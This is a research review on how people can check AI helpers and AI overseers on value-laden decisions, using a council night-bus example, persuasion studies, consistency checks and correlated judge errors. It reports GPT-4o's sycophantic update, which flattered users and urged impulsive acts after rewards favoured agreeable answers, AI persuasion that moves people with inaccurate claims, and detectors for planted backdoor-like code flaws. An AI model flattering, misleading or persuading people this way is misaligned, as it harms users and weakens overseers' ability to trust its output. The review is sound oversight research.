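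Wen and colleagues found an example of this difference. Other researchers had trained a model to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appeared. A detector that examined the model's internal activity scored 99.3% at identifying the flawed code, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on their own model, whose errors nobody had planted, it did little better than guessing. Given the criticisms of their training setup, these errors may not be typical either, but the detector's success on planted errors still didn't predict how it would do on them.

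A council could plant an error in the report on its night bus by deleting the sentence about passengers without smartphones. It could then see whether the AI critic, or the official, points out that there is no explanation of how people will book the taxis. The council would know the sentence was missing because it had removed it, and could run this test without deciding whether the taxi scheme was fair.

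### Which parts of a value question researchers can test

Kenton and colleagues say that methods like debate are most needed for tasks such as subjective value judgements, which have no correct labels to train on. For the same reason, their experiment couldn't include such judgements. All of the experiments above use questions whose answers don't depend on what the judge would endorse. To conclude that a method also judges values well, we would need a further argument that success on these questions carries over to questions about values. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate will help with less clear-cut tasks, but they describe this as a hypothesis they didn't test.

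An answer key also covers only the questions in it, so a perfect score doesn't rule out the side effects on later judgements that Holland and colleagues describe.

But much of a dispute about values isn't about values, and researchers can test those parts with hidden answers or planted errors. For the night bus, they include:

- **Factual premises.** The council can time the taxis and count the passengers without smartphones, then hide the results and see whether the official reaches the right figures with her helper's assistance.
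- **Logical and arithmetical steps.** If the helper argues that the scheme is affordable because each journey costs less, the conclusion doesn't follow unless the number of journeys stays about the same. The council can plant a gap like this and see who notices.
- **Reports of what people said.** A cleaner can compare the helper's summary of her objection with what she told it.
- **Rules that the council has already adopted.** If the council has decided that no regular passenger may pay a higher fare, there is a correct answer to whether the scheme breaks that rule, whatever anyone thinks of the rule.

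These tests would have caught the original fault in the official's report, but she could not use them to decide how much a cleaner's longer journey home should count against a lower cost to taxpayers. The council could ask a panel of ethicists to write an answer key for that question. But if the official disagreed with the key, the council would know only that she and the panel had reached different verdicts.

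## Studies of value questions, where nobody holds the answer

On value-laden questions, researchers can change the help that judges receive and measure how much the verdicts change. They can't mark the verdicts right or wrong, because there is no answer key.

### Two copies of the same judge

In the simplest test of this kind, David Krueger imagined two copies of himself facing the same decision, copy A with AI helpers and copy B alone. If they decided differently, he was more inclined to trust B, because he worried that the helpers might have had an undesirable influence on A.

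Suppose the copies are of the council official deciding about the night bus. The case for B is that faults in the helpers can't affect her. She may be ignorant or biased, but people have long experience of how unaided officials go wrong, and councils have hearings and appeals to catch some of their mistakes. Nobody has comparable experience of officials advised by a very capable AI. A can't reliably judge her own session, since she might be pleased with it whether it informed or misled her.

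The case for A is that she may know more than B, and helpers would be pointless if we always sided with B. A can also ignore her helpers, so in principle she has everything B has, but she has to be able to tell which advice to ignore.

Suppose A refuses the taxi scheme because her helper told her about the cleaners without smartphones, while B approves it because she has never heard of them. Most people would trust A. They would trust B instead if the helper had hidden the cleaners from A and B had met one at a bus stop. In both cases we trust the copy who knows about the cleaners, and the council can identify that copy by asking the cleaners about their phones. But if both copies know the same facts and still disagree about how much a cleaner's journey home matters, the council cannot choose between them this way.

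A third copy, C, would help separate these cases. The council could give C a plain list of the factual claims from A's session that an auditor had verified, but not the conversation itself. If C agrees with A, the verified facts were probably enough to produce A's verdict. If C agrees with B, something else probably moved A, such as a false claim, the order of the material or the helper's tone. This test has a gap because the helper chose which facts could appear on the list, and honest but one-sided evidence can lead to a worse choice.

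Researchers can't copy an official, but they can randomly assign many people to different kinds of help. The groups will be alike on average, so a large difference between their verdicts is probably due to the help. This comparison measures only the average effect, so it may show no change if a helper pushes half the judges one way and half the other.

### How far an AI can move political opinions

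Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people, who held 18,978 conversations. Three were about political opinions. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. A control group, which roughly corresponds to Krueger's copy B, chatted with an AI about something neutral.

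| Human persuaders | Shift towards the position, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

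The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours on research. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

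In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with the control group, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage in the opinion experiments seems to come from delivering more information. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and replied almost instantly. When the team limited its replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims also tended to persuade people more. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments that fit this explanation, including one in the United States, Canada and Poland in which AI persuaded voters with relevant facts and evidence.

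This is not reassuring, because people did not seem to be responding specifically to true information. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants also seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. These findings weaken the argument that copy A can ignore bad advice.

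These AIs were instructed to argue for one side. The results therefore apply most directly to consultancy and less directly to debate, where an opponent can reply. They are little evidence about a helper that only retrieves documents. The participants were also paid volunteers with no responsibility for the policies, and an official might check more carefully.

### Moral advice

People tend to trust AI less than they trust other people on moral questions, but its advice still changes their judgements. In the first of three studies in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), participants considered everyday moral dilemmas. They rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models, yet the two were equally persuasive.

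*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) describes a similar pattern among 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human advisers more than AI ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian (aimed at the best overall outcome). But they still tended to move towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological (based on duties or rules). So if an official says she is wary of her AI helper, that is poor evidence that it hasn't influenced her.

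High trust wouldn't show that the advice was good either. The psychologist Jim Everett, discussing related research in the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, said that trust depends partly on whether people are comfortable with the kind of moral reasoning an AI uses, not just on its accuracy.

In Landes and colleagues' third study, a language model gave a moral recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. The recommendation was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. The team concluded that people defer to the model one response at a time. They contrast this with being convinced by the model's reasons, which can help someone's moral understanding grow.

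Under the plain endorsement definition, it makes no difference whether the official weighed the helper's reasons or just adopted its recommendation. A designer could also require that the reasons influenced her. The third study suggests checking this across a group of judges by removing the reasons and seeing whether just as many agree with the recommendation. If they do, the reasons probably had little influence. This check doesn't require anyone to know which recommendation was right.

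### AI-mediated group deliberation

An AI can also help a group find a position that its members share. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing an AI mediator with 5,734 people. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a social or political question. The AI drafted a statement meant to express their common ground, the members criticised it, and the AI revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Their views often converged afterwards. The team found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly demographically representative of the UK.

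The members' high endorsement is hard to interpret as evidence of a better verdict. The system chose among its drafts by predicting how strongly each member would endorse them, so high endorsement shows that it worked as designed. The members may have converged because they understood each other better or because the AI produced wording vague enough for everyone to accept.

The team also analysed the statements and found that successful ones gave weight to dissenting opinions while respecting the majority. A check like this can show when a mediator drops the minority's objections, even if the group is happy with the result. How much weight those objections deserve is still a question of values.

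### The assigned-side test

In an assigned-side test, two randomly chosen groups of judges answer the same question. The helper argues for a policy to one group and against it to the other. Suppose 70% of the first group endorse the policy but only 35% of the second do.

Whoever chooses the helper's side then also chooses the majority verdict, since the policy wins by more than two to one in the first group and loses by nearly two to one in the second. With 200 judges in each group, the margin of error on the 35-point gap would be about 9 percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

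The gap is also the minimum share of judges whose verdicts depend on which side the helper takes. The true share could be larger, because some judges might react against whatever the helper argues. Both columns below would produce 70% and 35%.

| How a judge responds | If nobody reacts against the helper | If as many as possible do |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses the policy either way | 35% | 5% |
| Rejects it either way | 30% | 0% |
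| Follows the helper | 35% | 65% |
| Does the opposite of what the helper argues | 0% | 30% |

The helper's side therefore makes a difference to at least 35% of judges and at most 95%.

The council can't learn from these results which verdict is right. The helper that argued against the policy misled people if the policy is fair, and the other helper did if it is unfair, but the numbers would be the same either way. Adding a group without a helper doesn't resolve this. If 50% of unaided judges endorsed the policy, we could say that one helper raised the rate by 20 points and the other lowered it by 15, but treating 50% as the correct rate would mean trusting copy B without further argument.

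Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed the agent score difference, which also compares the scores an AI gets when arguing for each side. But without an answer key, researchers can measure only the size of the gap.

A small gap isn't always good. The judges may have reasoned so well that the helper's side didn't matter, or they may have ignored the helper. A large gap can also be harmless, since each helper may have supplied true and relevant facts that the other left out. The council could test this by letting every judge hear both sides, then swapping which AI argues for which side. If the swap still changes the result, the result depends partly on which AI is the better advocate.

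There is some evidence that AI can move people either toward a belief or away from it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one experiment in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs and another in which it persuaded people to reject them. Conspiracy beliefs are claims about facts, so it is clear which experiment moved people in the wrong direction.

An AI may favour a side even when nobody assigns it one. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes research in which language models consistently preferred inaction to action in moral dilemmas and answered "no" more often than "yes". A helper biased towards "no" might advise against the taxis if the council asks whether to replace the bus, and against the bus if it asks whether to keep it.

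### Judgements recorded beforehand

If the official writes down her verdict before she meets the helper, the helper cannot change that record. The verdict is then independent of the session, but its authority can be disputed because she knew less when she wrote it. Holding her to it would prevent her from learning anything, and judging every outcome by a person's initial preferences has the same problem. AI may also have influenced her first verdict. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics.

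Comparing a judge's verdicts before and after assistance also doesn't show whether her judgement has improved. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about preferences in *Full-Stack Alignment*. If someone ranks career above relationships, the ranking looks the same whether she is ambitious or has given in to social pressure. They want AI systems to distinguish a person who has reconsidered what is important from one whose values have drifted through manipulation. They argue that a preference ranking can't support this distinction, and that deciding what counts as "full information" requires value judgements from outside the ranking.

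Their alternative is to record more about people's values, including why people hold them. This would make some changes easier to understand. But they describe a good change as one the person would endorse after further reflection and deliberation. If the same helper guides that reflection, it again influences whether the change counts as good.

The official could borrow part of the idea by writing down her reasons along with her verdict. Suppose she writes before the session that she will reject any scheme that more than 2% of regular passengers can't use. If she later approves one that 6% can't use, she has either broken her rule or changed her mind. She may have a good reason for changing her mind, since a rule like this can be too strict, but the council can now ask for that reason and check whether the helper suggested it.

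### Asking the judge again later

The official could also give a second verdict without the helper months after the session, when some of the helper's influence may have worn off. Hackenburg and colleagues tried this in September 2026, in a follow-up that was not part of their original plan. In it, 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments rated the same positions again, five to ten months after their conversations.

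| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect at the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

The AI still had a small but detectable effect, while the humans' effect was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversations. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

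The timing of a verdict can therefore matter a great deal. People forget good arguments as well as bad ones, so the later opinion is not necessarily the real one. A participant who supported a policy because of accurate statistics might return to her old view because she no longer remembered them. In the same way, the official might go back to approving the taxis because she had forgotten about the cleaners.

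The council could reduce this problem by giving her the verified facts in writing before asking again. This would test whether she still reaches the same verdict without the conversation.

A delay also can't reveal an influence that doesn't wear off, as with Bob the contented conspiracy theorist. The follow-up measured what remained after one or a few short conversations, but an official might consult her helper every week. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

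### People outside the process, and the GPT-4o update

People who haven't used the helper can notice things it has hidden from the judge. For example, a cleaner knows whether she has a smartphone, even if the report is wrong about it. But outsiders lose some of this independence if they work only from the helper's report. The council also has to choose whom to ask, and neither taxpayers nor cleaners are neutral about the cost of a bus. The cleaner is a good authority on how the scheme would affect her, but other residents can dispute her view of what the town owes her.

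OpenAI faced a conflict between different groups of judges in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

The training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, the company's evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it.

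Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. They didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's launch process had no evaluation for sycophancy. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and chose the approval. Within two days of completing the rollout, it could see that the model wasn't behaving as expected, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI later described the launch as "the wrong call".

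The users' approval had the same weakness as an official's approval of her own helper, because the model was flattering the people judging it. The testers had also talked to the model, but they could compare it with a written standard that the update couldn't change. OpenAI describes them as people who had internalised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy.

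In its first statement about the problem, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This is a reason to ask users again later, as well as asking testers.

We should be careful about generalising from one case, especially one the company described afterwards. Testers' doubts about a successful launch would attract much less attention, so we can't infer from this case how often such doubts are justified. A user who liked the update could also object that the Model Spec is only OpenAI's opinion about how agreeable an assistant should be, though this is less convincing when the model urges someone to act impulsively, because the consequences can be bad for her even if she enjoyed the conversation.

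OpenAI said it would block launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good. This gives testers more power, but the company still decides which of their doubts to act on.

### Claude's endorsement of its constitution

Training can influence a judge more thoroughly than conversation does. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and character Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to have. Anthropic hopes Claude will reflect carefully on these values and genuinely endorse them. It asks current Claude models for feedback on the document, and several commented on drafts and wrote first versions of some passages.

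Claude's endorsement of the constitution is weak evidence that Anthropic chose the right values. Anthropic uses the constitution at various stages of training. Claude also uses it to produce training material for future models, including rankings of possible responses and responses that fit the constitution's values. In a separate account of its alignment methods, Anthropic describes training Claude on artificial documents that agree with the constitution and on examples of how to answer difficult questions. We would expect a model trained this way to endorse the constitution even if the constitution had serious faults.

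A calculation with invented numbers shows how little the endorsement adds. Suppose a trained model would endorse a good constitution 95% of the time and a flawed one 90% of the time. If the constitution is initially as likely to be good as flawed, an endorsement raises the probability that it is good from 50% to only about 51%. A refusal would lower it to about 33%, because a refusal is twice as likely when the constitution is flawed.

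Disagreement can therefore be more informative than agreement, and Anthropic wants to know if Claude comes to disagree after genuine reflection. But disagreement could also mean that the training went wrong, so it wouldn't prove that the constitution was at fault.

Anthropic also wants Claude's endorsement because it thinks that merely imposed values are likely to be brittle, and that a model will hold more firmly to values it understands and endorses. Researchers could test this by observing how models behave under pressure. Even if Anthropic is right, that doesn't show that the values are good, since a model could hold just as firmly to bad ones.

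Anthropic also doesn't want Claude's safety to depend on Claude accepting Anthropic's reasoning, because the company may fail to give Claude the values it intends. It therefore asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, even if Claude disagrees with the argument for it. Human overseers would need a way to judge the constitution that doesn't depend on Claude's opinion. Anthropic asked people outside the company for comments, including a priest and a bishop. Their values didn't come from training on the document, although Anthropic chose whom to thank for detailed feedback and made the final decisions about what to change.

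## Consistency and agreement between judges as evidence of error

Without an answer key, we can still compare verdicts with each other. An official who calls a scheme fair in the morning and unfair in the afternoon, though nothing has changed, has made a mistake, and we can know this without judging the scheme ourselves. We can also ask several separately built judges the same question and see whether they agree.

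### Checking a judge's answers against each other

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) looks for groups of questions whose correct answers must satisfy some relationship, then checks whether a model's answers satisfy it. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the model gives only a 40% chance of getting through, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, though we can't tell which.

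They tried four checks on forecasts by GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo.

| Check | What should hold | GPT-3.5-turbo failures | GPT-4 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording the question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Forecasts of a world record never get worse in later years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
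| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The table counts only large failures, which for negation and paraphrase means a gap of more than 20 percentage points. Randomness in the models' answers explained less than a fifth of the large paraphrase failures.

Both models are now old, but even a system far better than people at a task can fail consistency checks. Leela Chess Zero plays chess at a superhuman level. Fluri and colleagues rotated or mirrored positions without pawns, which doesn't change who should win. In 0.6% of these positions, Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. In another position, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at 0% after Black played it.

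*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) extended the method to ten checks and measured inconsistency by how much money a trader could make from it. If a forecaster gives the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance each of winning an election, a trader can sell it two bets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if the Democrats win and one that pays $1 if the Republicans win. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

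More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. Some consistency checks, including one on conditional probabilities, had a correlation with accuracy above 0.9, while others correlated only weakly. This suggests that developers could use consistency as an early sign of accuracy on questions about the distant future. But Paleka and colleagues could measure the correlation only because the forecast events had since happened, and nobody can do the same for verdicts about fairness, which no later event will confirm or refute.

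### Contradictory verdicts on a value question

Suppose the official deciding about the night bus answers yes when the council asks, "Is it fair to replace the bus with taxis?" A month later, with the same facts, she also answers yes to "Is it unfair to replace the bus with taxis?" At least one verdict is wrong, but her answers can't show us which one. The second is wrong if the scheme is fair, and the first is wrong if it is unfair, but her answers are the same in both cases.

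The contradiction shows an error even under the plain endorsement definition. That definition makes both verdicts correct, so the scheme would be both fair and unfair. A defender has to say which verdict counts, and can then no longer claim that whatever the official endorses is correct. We can identify the error because a statement and its negation can't both be true, and that rule doesn't depend on the helper or the judge.

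Splitting the question into parts can narrow the search. Suppose the official endorses three statements:

- A scheme is unfair if more than 2% of regular passengers can't use it.
- 6% of regular passengers can't use the taxis.
- The taxi scheme is fair.

These can't all be true. The council can check the second by counting passengers. If the count confirms it, the mistake is either in her rule or in her final verdict, and the council can't tell which by counting.

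Contradictions also give a minimum for a judge's error rate. Suppose she answers 100 yes-or-no questions, each in a positive and a negative form, and contradicts herself on 10 of them. If every question has one right answer, one verdict in each of those 10 pairs must be wrong. In each of the other 90 pairs, the verdicts are either both right or both wrong. Between 10 and 190 of her 200 verdicts are therefore wrong, which is an error rate between 5% and 95%.

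Language models do contradict themselves on moral questions. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) describes asking models whether a hospital "should override" or "should not override" a refusal. Many models changed position when a dilemma was reworded without changing its content. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answers. They concluded that this undermined earlier research on the models' moral preferences.

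Other checks require a moral premise as well as logic. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again with the suspects' criminal records changed. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model denied bail to a suspect but granted it to the same suspect with a worse record. These decisions reveal an error only if a worse record never strengthens the case for bail. Hardly anyone would dispute that premise, but it is a claim about what matters in a bail decision.

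The premise is more doubtful when the change is in how someone tells the story. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen, 2026) reports 129,156 judgments by four models. Small wording changes reversed 7.5% of verdicts, within the 4–13% range for models that answered the same question again. Changing the point of view reversed 24.3%, although the underlying conflict was the same.

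Some of these reversals may be reasonable if a first-person account suggests something about the situation that a neutral account doesn't. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) notes that people's moral judgements also depend on context, including how emotionally striking a case is and how closely the people in it are related. Before calling such a shift an error, we have to decide that the factor behind it shouldn't matter, and many people think it does matter whether the person in need is a stranger or one's mother.

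The same difficulty arises with answers to different questions. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) translates models' moral answers into formal logic to find contradictions between them. One model treated an equal distribution as obligatory in one answer and an opposing policy as permissible in another. These answers conflict if the obligation is unconditional, but they may not if it applies only in the situation the first prompt described.

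Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) were more positive about models' consistency in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*. They compared answers to more than 8,000 questions across paraphrases, translations, related questions, and multiple-choice and open-ended formats. Large models were at least as consistent as the human participants. The models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia, where an overseer most needs help, than on uncontroversial ones. But someone can consider euthanasia morally acceptable and oppose legalising it without contradicting herself.

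### Why passing the checks proves little

An official who always forgets passengers without smartphones may give the same verdict however the council words the question. Christiano's "virus" answer is an extreme case of the same problem, because it makes everyone who reads it repeat it, so no reader would give two different answers.

Research on truth probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, shows how little consistency can establish. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues tried to train a probe to detect what a language model knows without using labels for which answers were true. They reasoned that truth has consistency properties that few other features of a model are likely to share.

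Their method turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, x⁺ with the answer yes and x⁻ with the answer no. The probe gives each text a score p between 0 and 1, and training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two scores add up to 1. The second is zero when at least one of the scores is 0. A probe therefore does perfectly if it always gives 1 to one answer and 0 to the other.

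Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can achieve this. For example, a probe could give 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" when the question begins with a vowel, and do the opposite when it doesn't. Both terms would be zero, even though the probe's output would not depend on which answer is true. A probe that got every answer backwards would also be perfectly consistent.

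The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them, so the team ran experiments. In one, the model read film reviews, and the probes were meant to learn whether each review was positive. The team added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each review. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many had learned to detect the added word instead.

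A second experiment used a more realistic distraction. The text described Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everybody copies, then gave her opinion of the review. The team had chosen this opinion at random, and the probes learned to predict it.

Without these additions, the probes had classified the reviews well. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the methods find whichever feature is most prominent, which is sometimes the truth. They could tell whether a probe had found the truth because they knew the right label for each review. A developer who trained a similar probe on questions of fairness might find fairness, what the helper considers fair, or what most people consider fair, and the probe's answers could be equally consistent in each case.

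Making a system pass a consistency check makes the check less informative. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove inconsistencies. It improved on the checks they had optimised it for, but not on other checks, and its forecasts were no more accurate. Fluri and colleagues found something similar when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. The rate of large negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the rate of large paraphrase failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

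### Petersen's case for coherence

The philosopher Steve Petersen expects more from coherence when the subject is values. His *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) starts with a puzzle about how anyone could learn a final goal, one pursued for its own sake. Learning requires a standard by which the new goal is better than the old one, but then meeting that standard seems to have been the final goal all along.

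Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, suggests that overall coherence can be the standard. It is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. He calls it the "umpire" between a person's beliefs and values. Any belief or value can be revised, and when two conflict, the person gives up the one whose loss disrupts the rest less. Someone who wants grapes that are out of reach may look for a ladder or stop wanting the grapes, depending on what else they believe and want.

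Many philosophers recommend a similar method for ethics, called "wide reflective equilibrium". We adjust our principles to fit our judgements about particular cases, and our judgements to fit our principles, until they support each other. On this view, the official's contradictions show that there is a fault somewhere, and resolving them is also how she works out what is fair.

One objection is that someone could be coherent and evil. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a Caligula who consistently seeks to maximise suffering. He replies that because software can be copied, an AI would see no sharp line between its future self and its descendants, or between its own goals and its makers'. It would therefore have to take everyone's goals into account to make its own coherent. He gave only about a 30% chance that a superintelligent AI would automatically be ethical, partly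 because the argument needs many plausible claims to all be true.

In his later paper, he says that an agent can't pursue coherence alone, because it must already have some values to make coherent. He therefore proposes giving an AI many simple values that would lead to plausible ethical principles once it reconciled them.

One of his own examples shows how much then depends on the weights. A professor is choosing between jobs at Harvard and Columbia.

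| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Total with weights 5, 3, 2 | Total with weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 61 | 69 |

The professor could choose consistently with either set of weights. Petersen thinks people worry over such decisions because some weightings really are better for them than others. That may be true, but the professor can't find out which are better from consistency alone. Similarly, the official could resolve her contradiction by rejecting the taxis or by caring less about passengers who can't use them, and her view would be coherent either way.

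When judging values, we can therefore use coherence to rule out an incoherent set of verdicts, but we can't use it to choose between two coherent sets unless we already trust some of the values in them.

### When agreement is evidence

One judge can be consistent and still wrong, so it seems natural to ask several. The classic argument for this is the Condorcet jury theorem. If each judge is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as judges are added. For example, a majority of three judges who are each right 70% of the time is right 78.4% of the time.

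Independence is essential. If all three judges rely on the same false report, asking three of them is no better than asking one. A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much information is lost. Suppose there are n judges, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is r. Averaging over n independent judges would divide the variance due to their errors by n. With correlated errors, the variance is 1 + (n − 1)r times larger than that. The effective number of judges is therefore

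n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten judges count as ten independent judges if r is 0, about 1.8 (10 / 5.5) if r is 0.5, and one if r is 1. At r = 0.5, adding more judges hardly helps, since a hundred count as only 1.98 and the total can never exceed 1/r, which is 2.

### How often language models make the same errors

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven model families. The models' main task was to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.18 independent judges, compared with 5.79 for people.

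The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model's 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured correlations among judges that choose the better of two AI responses.

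| Judges | Task | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges built from five small open models | General preferences | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | General preferences | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| The same three models | Safety preferences | 71% | 0.60 | 1.37 |

The three leading models come from different companies, yet on general preferences they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Among these and three additional Gemini models, the average error correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between the Gemini models. Using judges from several companies may therefore add less independence than it seems to.

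Adding more independent judges helps only when they are also good enough. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07, and combining six leading models with five open ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.88 to 3.83. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three leading models.

Hossain and colleagues suspect that shared training data and methods contribute to the correlations, but their experiments don't identify the cause. Two earlier studies from 2025 also found correlated errors. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that they agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. Goel and colleagues found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. If that continues, a panel of very capable overseers could provide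 less independent evidence than today's panels.

The average correlation can also mislead. Hossain and colleagues found that it can fall even as the majority's decisions become less reliable, when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes and choose a voting method.

### Agreement and disagreement about values

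All of these correlations depend on an answer key, because r measures how often judges are wrong together. Without a key, we can measure only how often they agree, which includes cases where they are right.

Two overseers might agree on 82% of yes-or-no value questions because each is right 90% of the time and they make their mistakes independently. They would then both be right on 81% of the questions and both be wrong on 1%. They might also agree on 82% because they copy the same unreliable helper on 64% of the questions and each toss a coin on the rest, agreeing on half of those. The council couldn't distinguish these two cases from the agreement rate alone.

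When the three models agree with each other but not with the reference label on the safety preferences in the table, they may all have missed the same thing, or they may share a different view of which response is worse, one that people could reasonably hold. Counting these cases as errors means treating the labels as the standard for a question that partly depends on values.

Models can also agree about values because they learned from similar sources. Moore and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which models' answers leaned towards the values of people in places like Silicon Valley. If all the overseers learned mostly from smartphone owners, they might all consider app-booked taxis fair. The same concern applies to correlated errors in AI safety research and to plans that rely on AI philosophers converging on an answer.

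Agreement between overseers would be better evidence that they were right if they had less in common. A council assessing a taxi scheme could choose systems with different training data, feedback from people in different cultures, and separate helpers. If the systems still agreed that the scheme was unfair, shared training would be a less likely explanation, though they could still share a bias common to all the cultures involved.

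Disagreement about fairness is also harder to interpret than disagreement about facts. If two overseers disagree about how many passengers lack smartphones, at least one is wrong, but if they disagree about fairness, one may have made a mistake or they may give different weight to hardship and public spending. Someone who believes there is a single fact about fairness will still say one of them is wrong, while someone who defines fairness by what each community would endorse can accept both verdicts.

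Human disagreement isn't always noise either. Kohli cites research showing that people disagree systematically even about whether one sentence follows from another. A majority vote counts the minority's view as error, which may be unjustified if, for example, the minority are the people who take the bus.

The council can still use disagreement to decide where to look more closely. It can ask both overseers for the facts behind their verdicts and check those facts. If both accept that 6% of regular passengers can't book a taxi and they still disagree, adding overseers would show how common each view is among them, but not which is right.

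## Trusting a method on value questions because it succeeded on checkable ones

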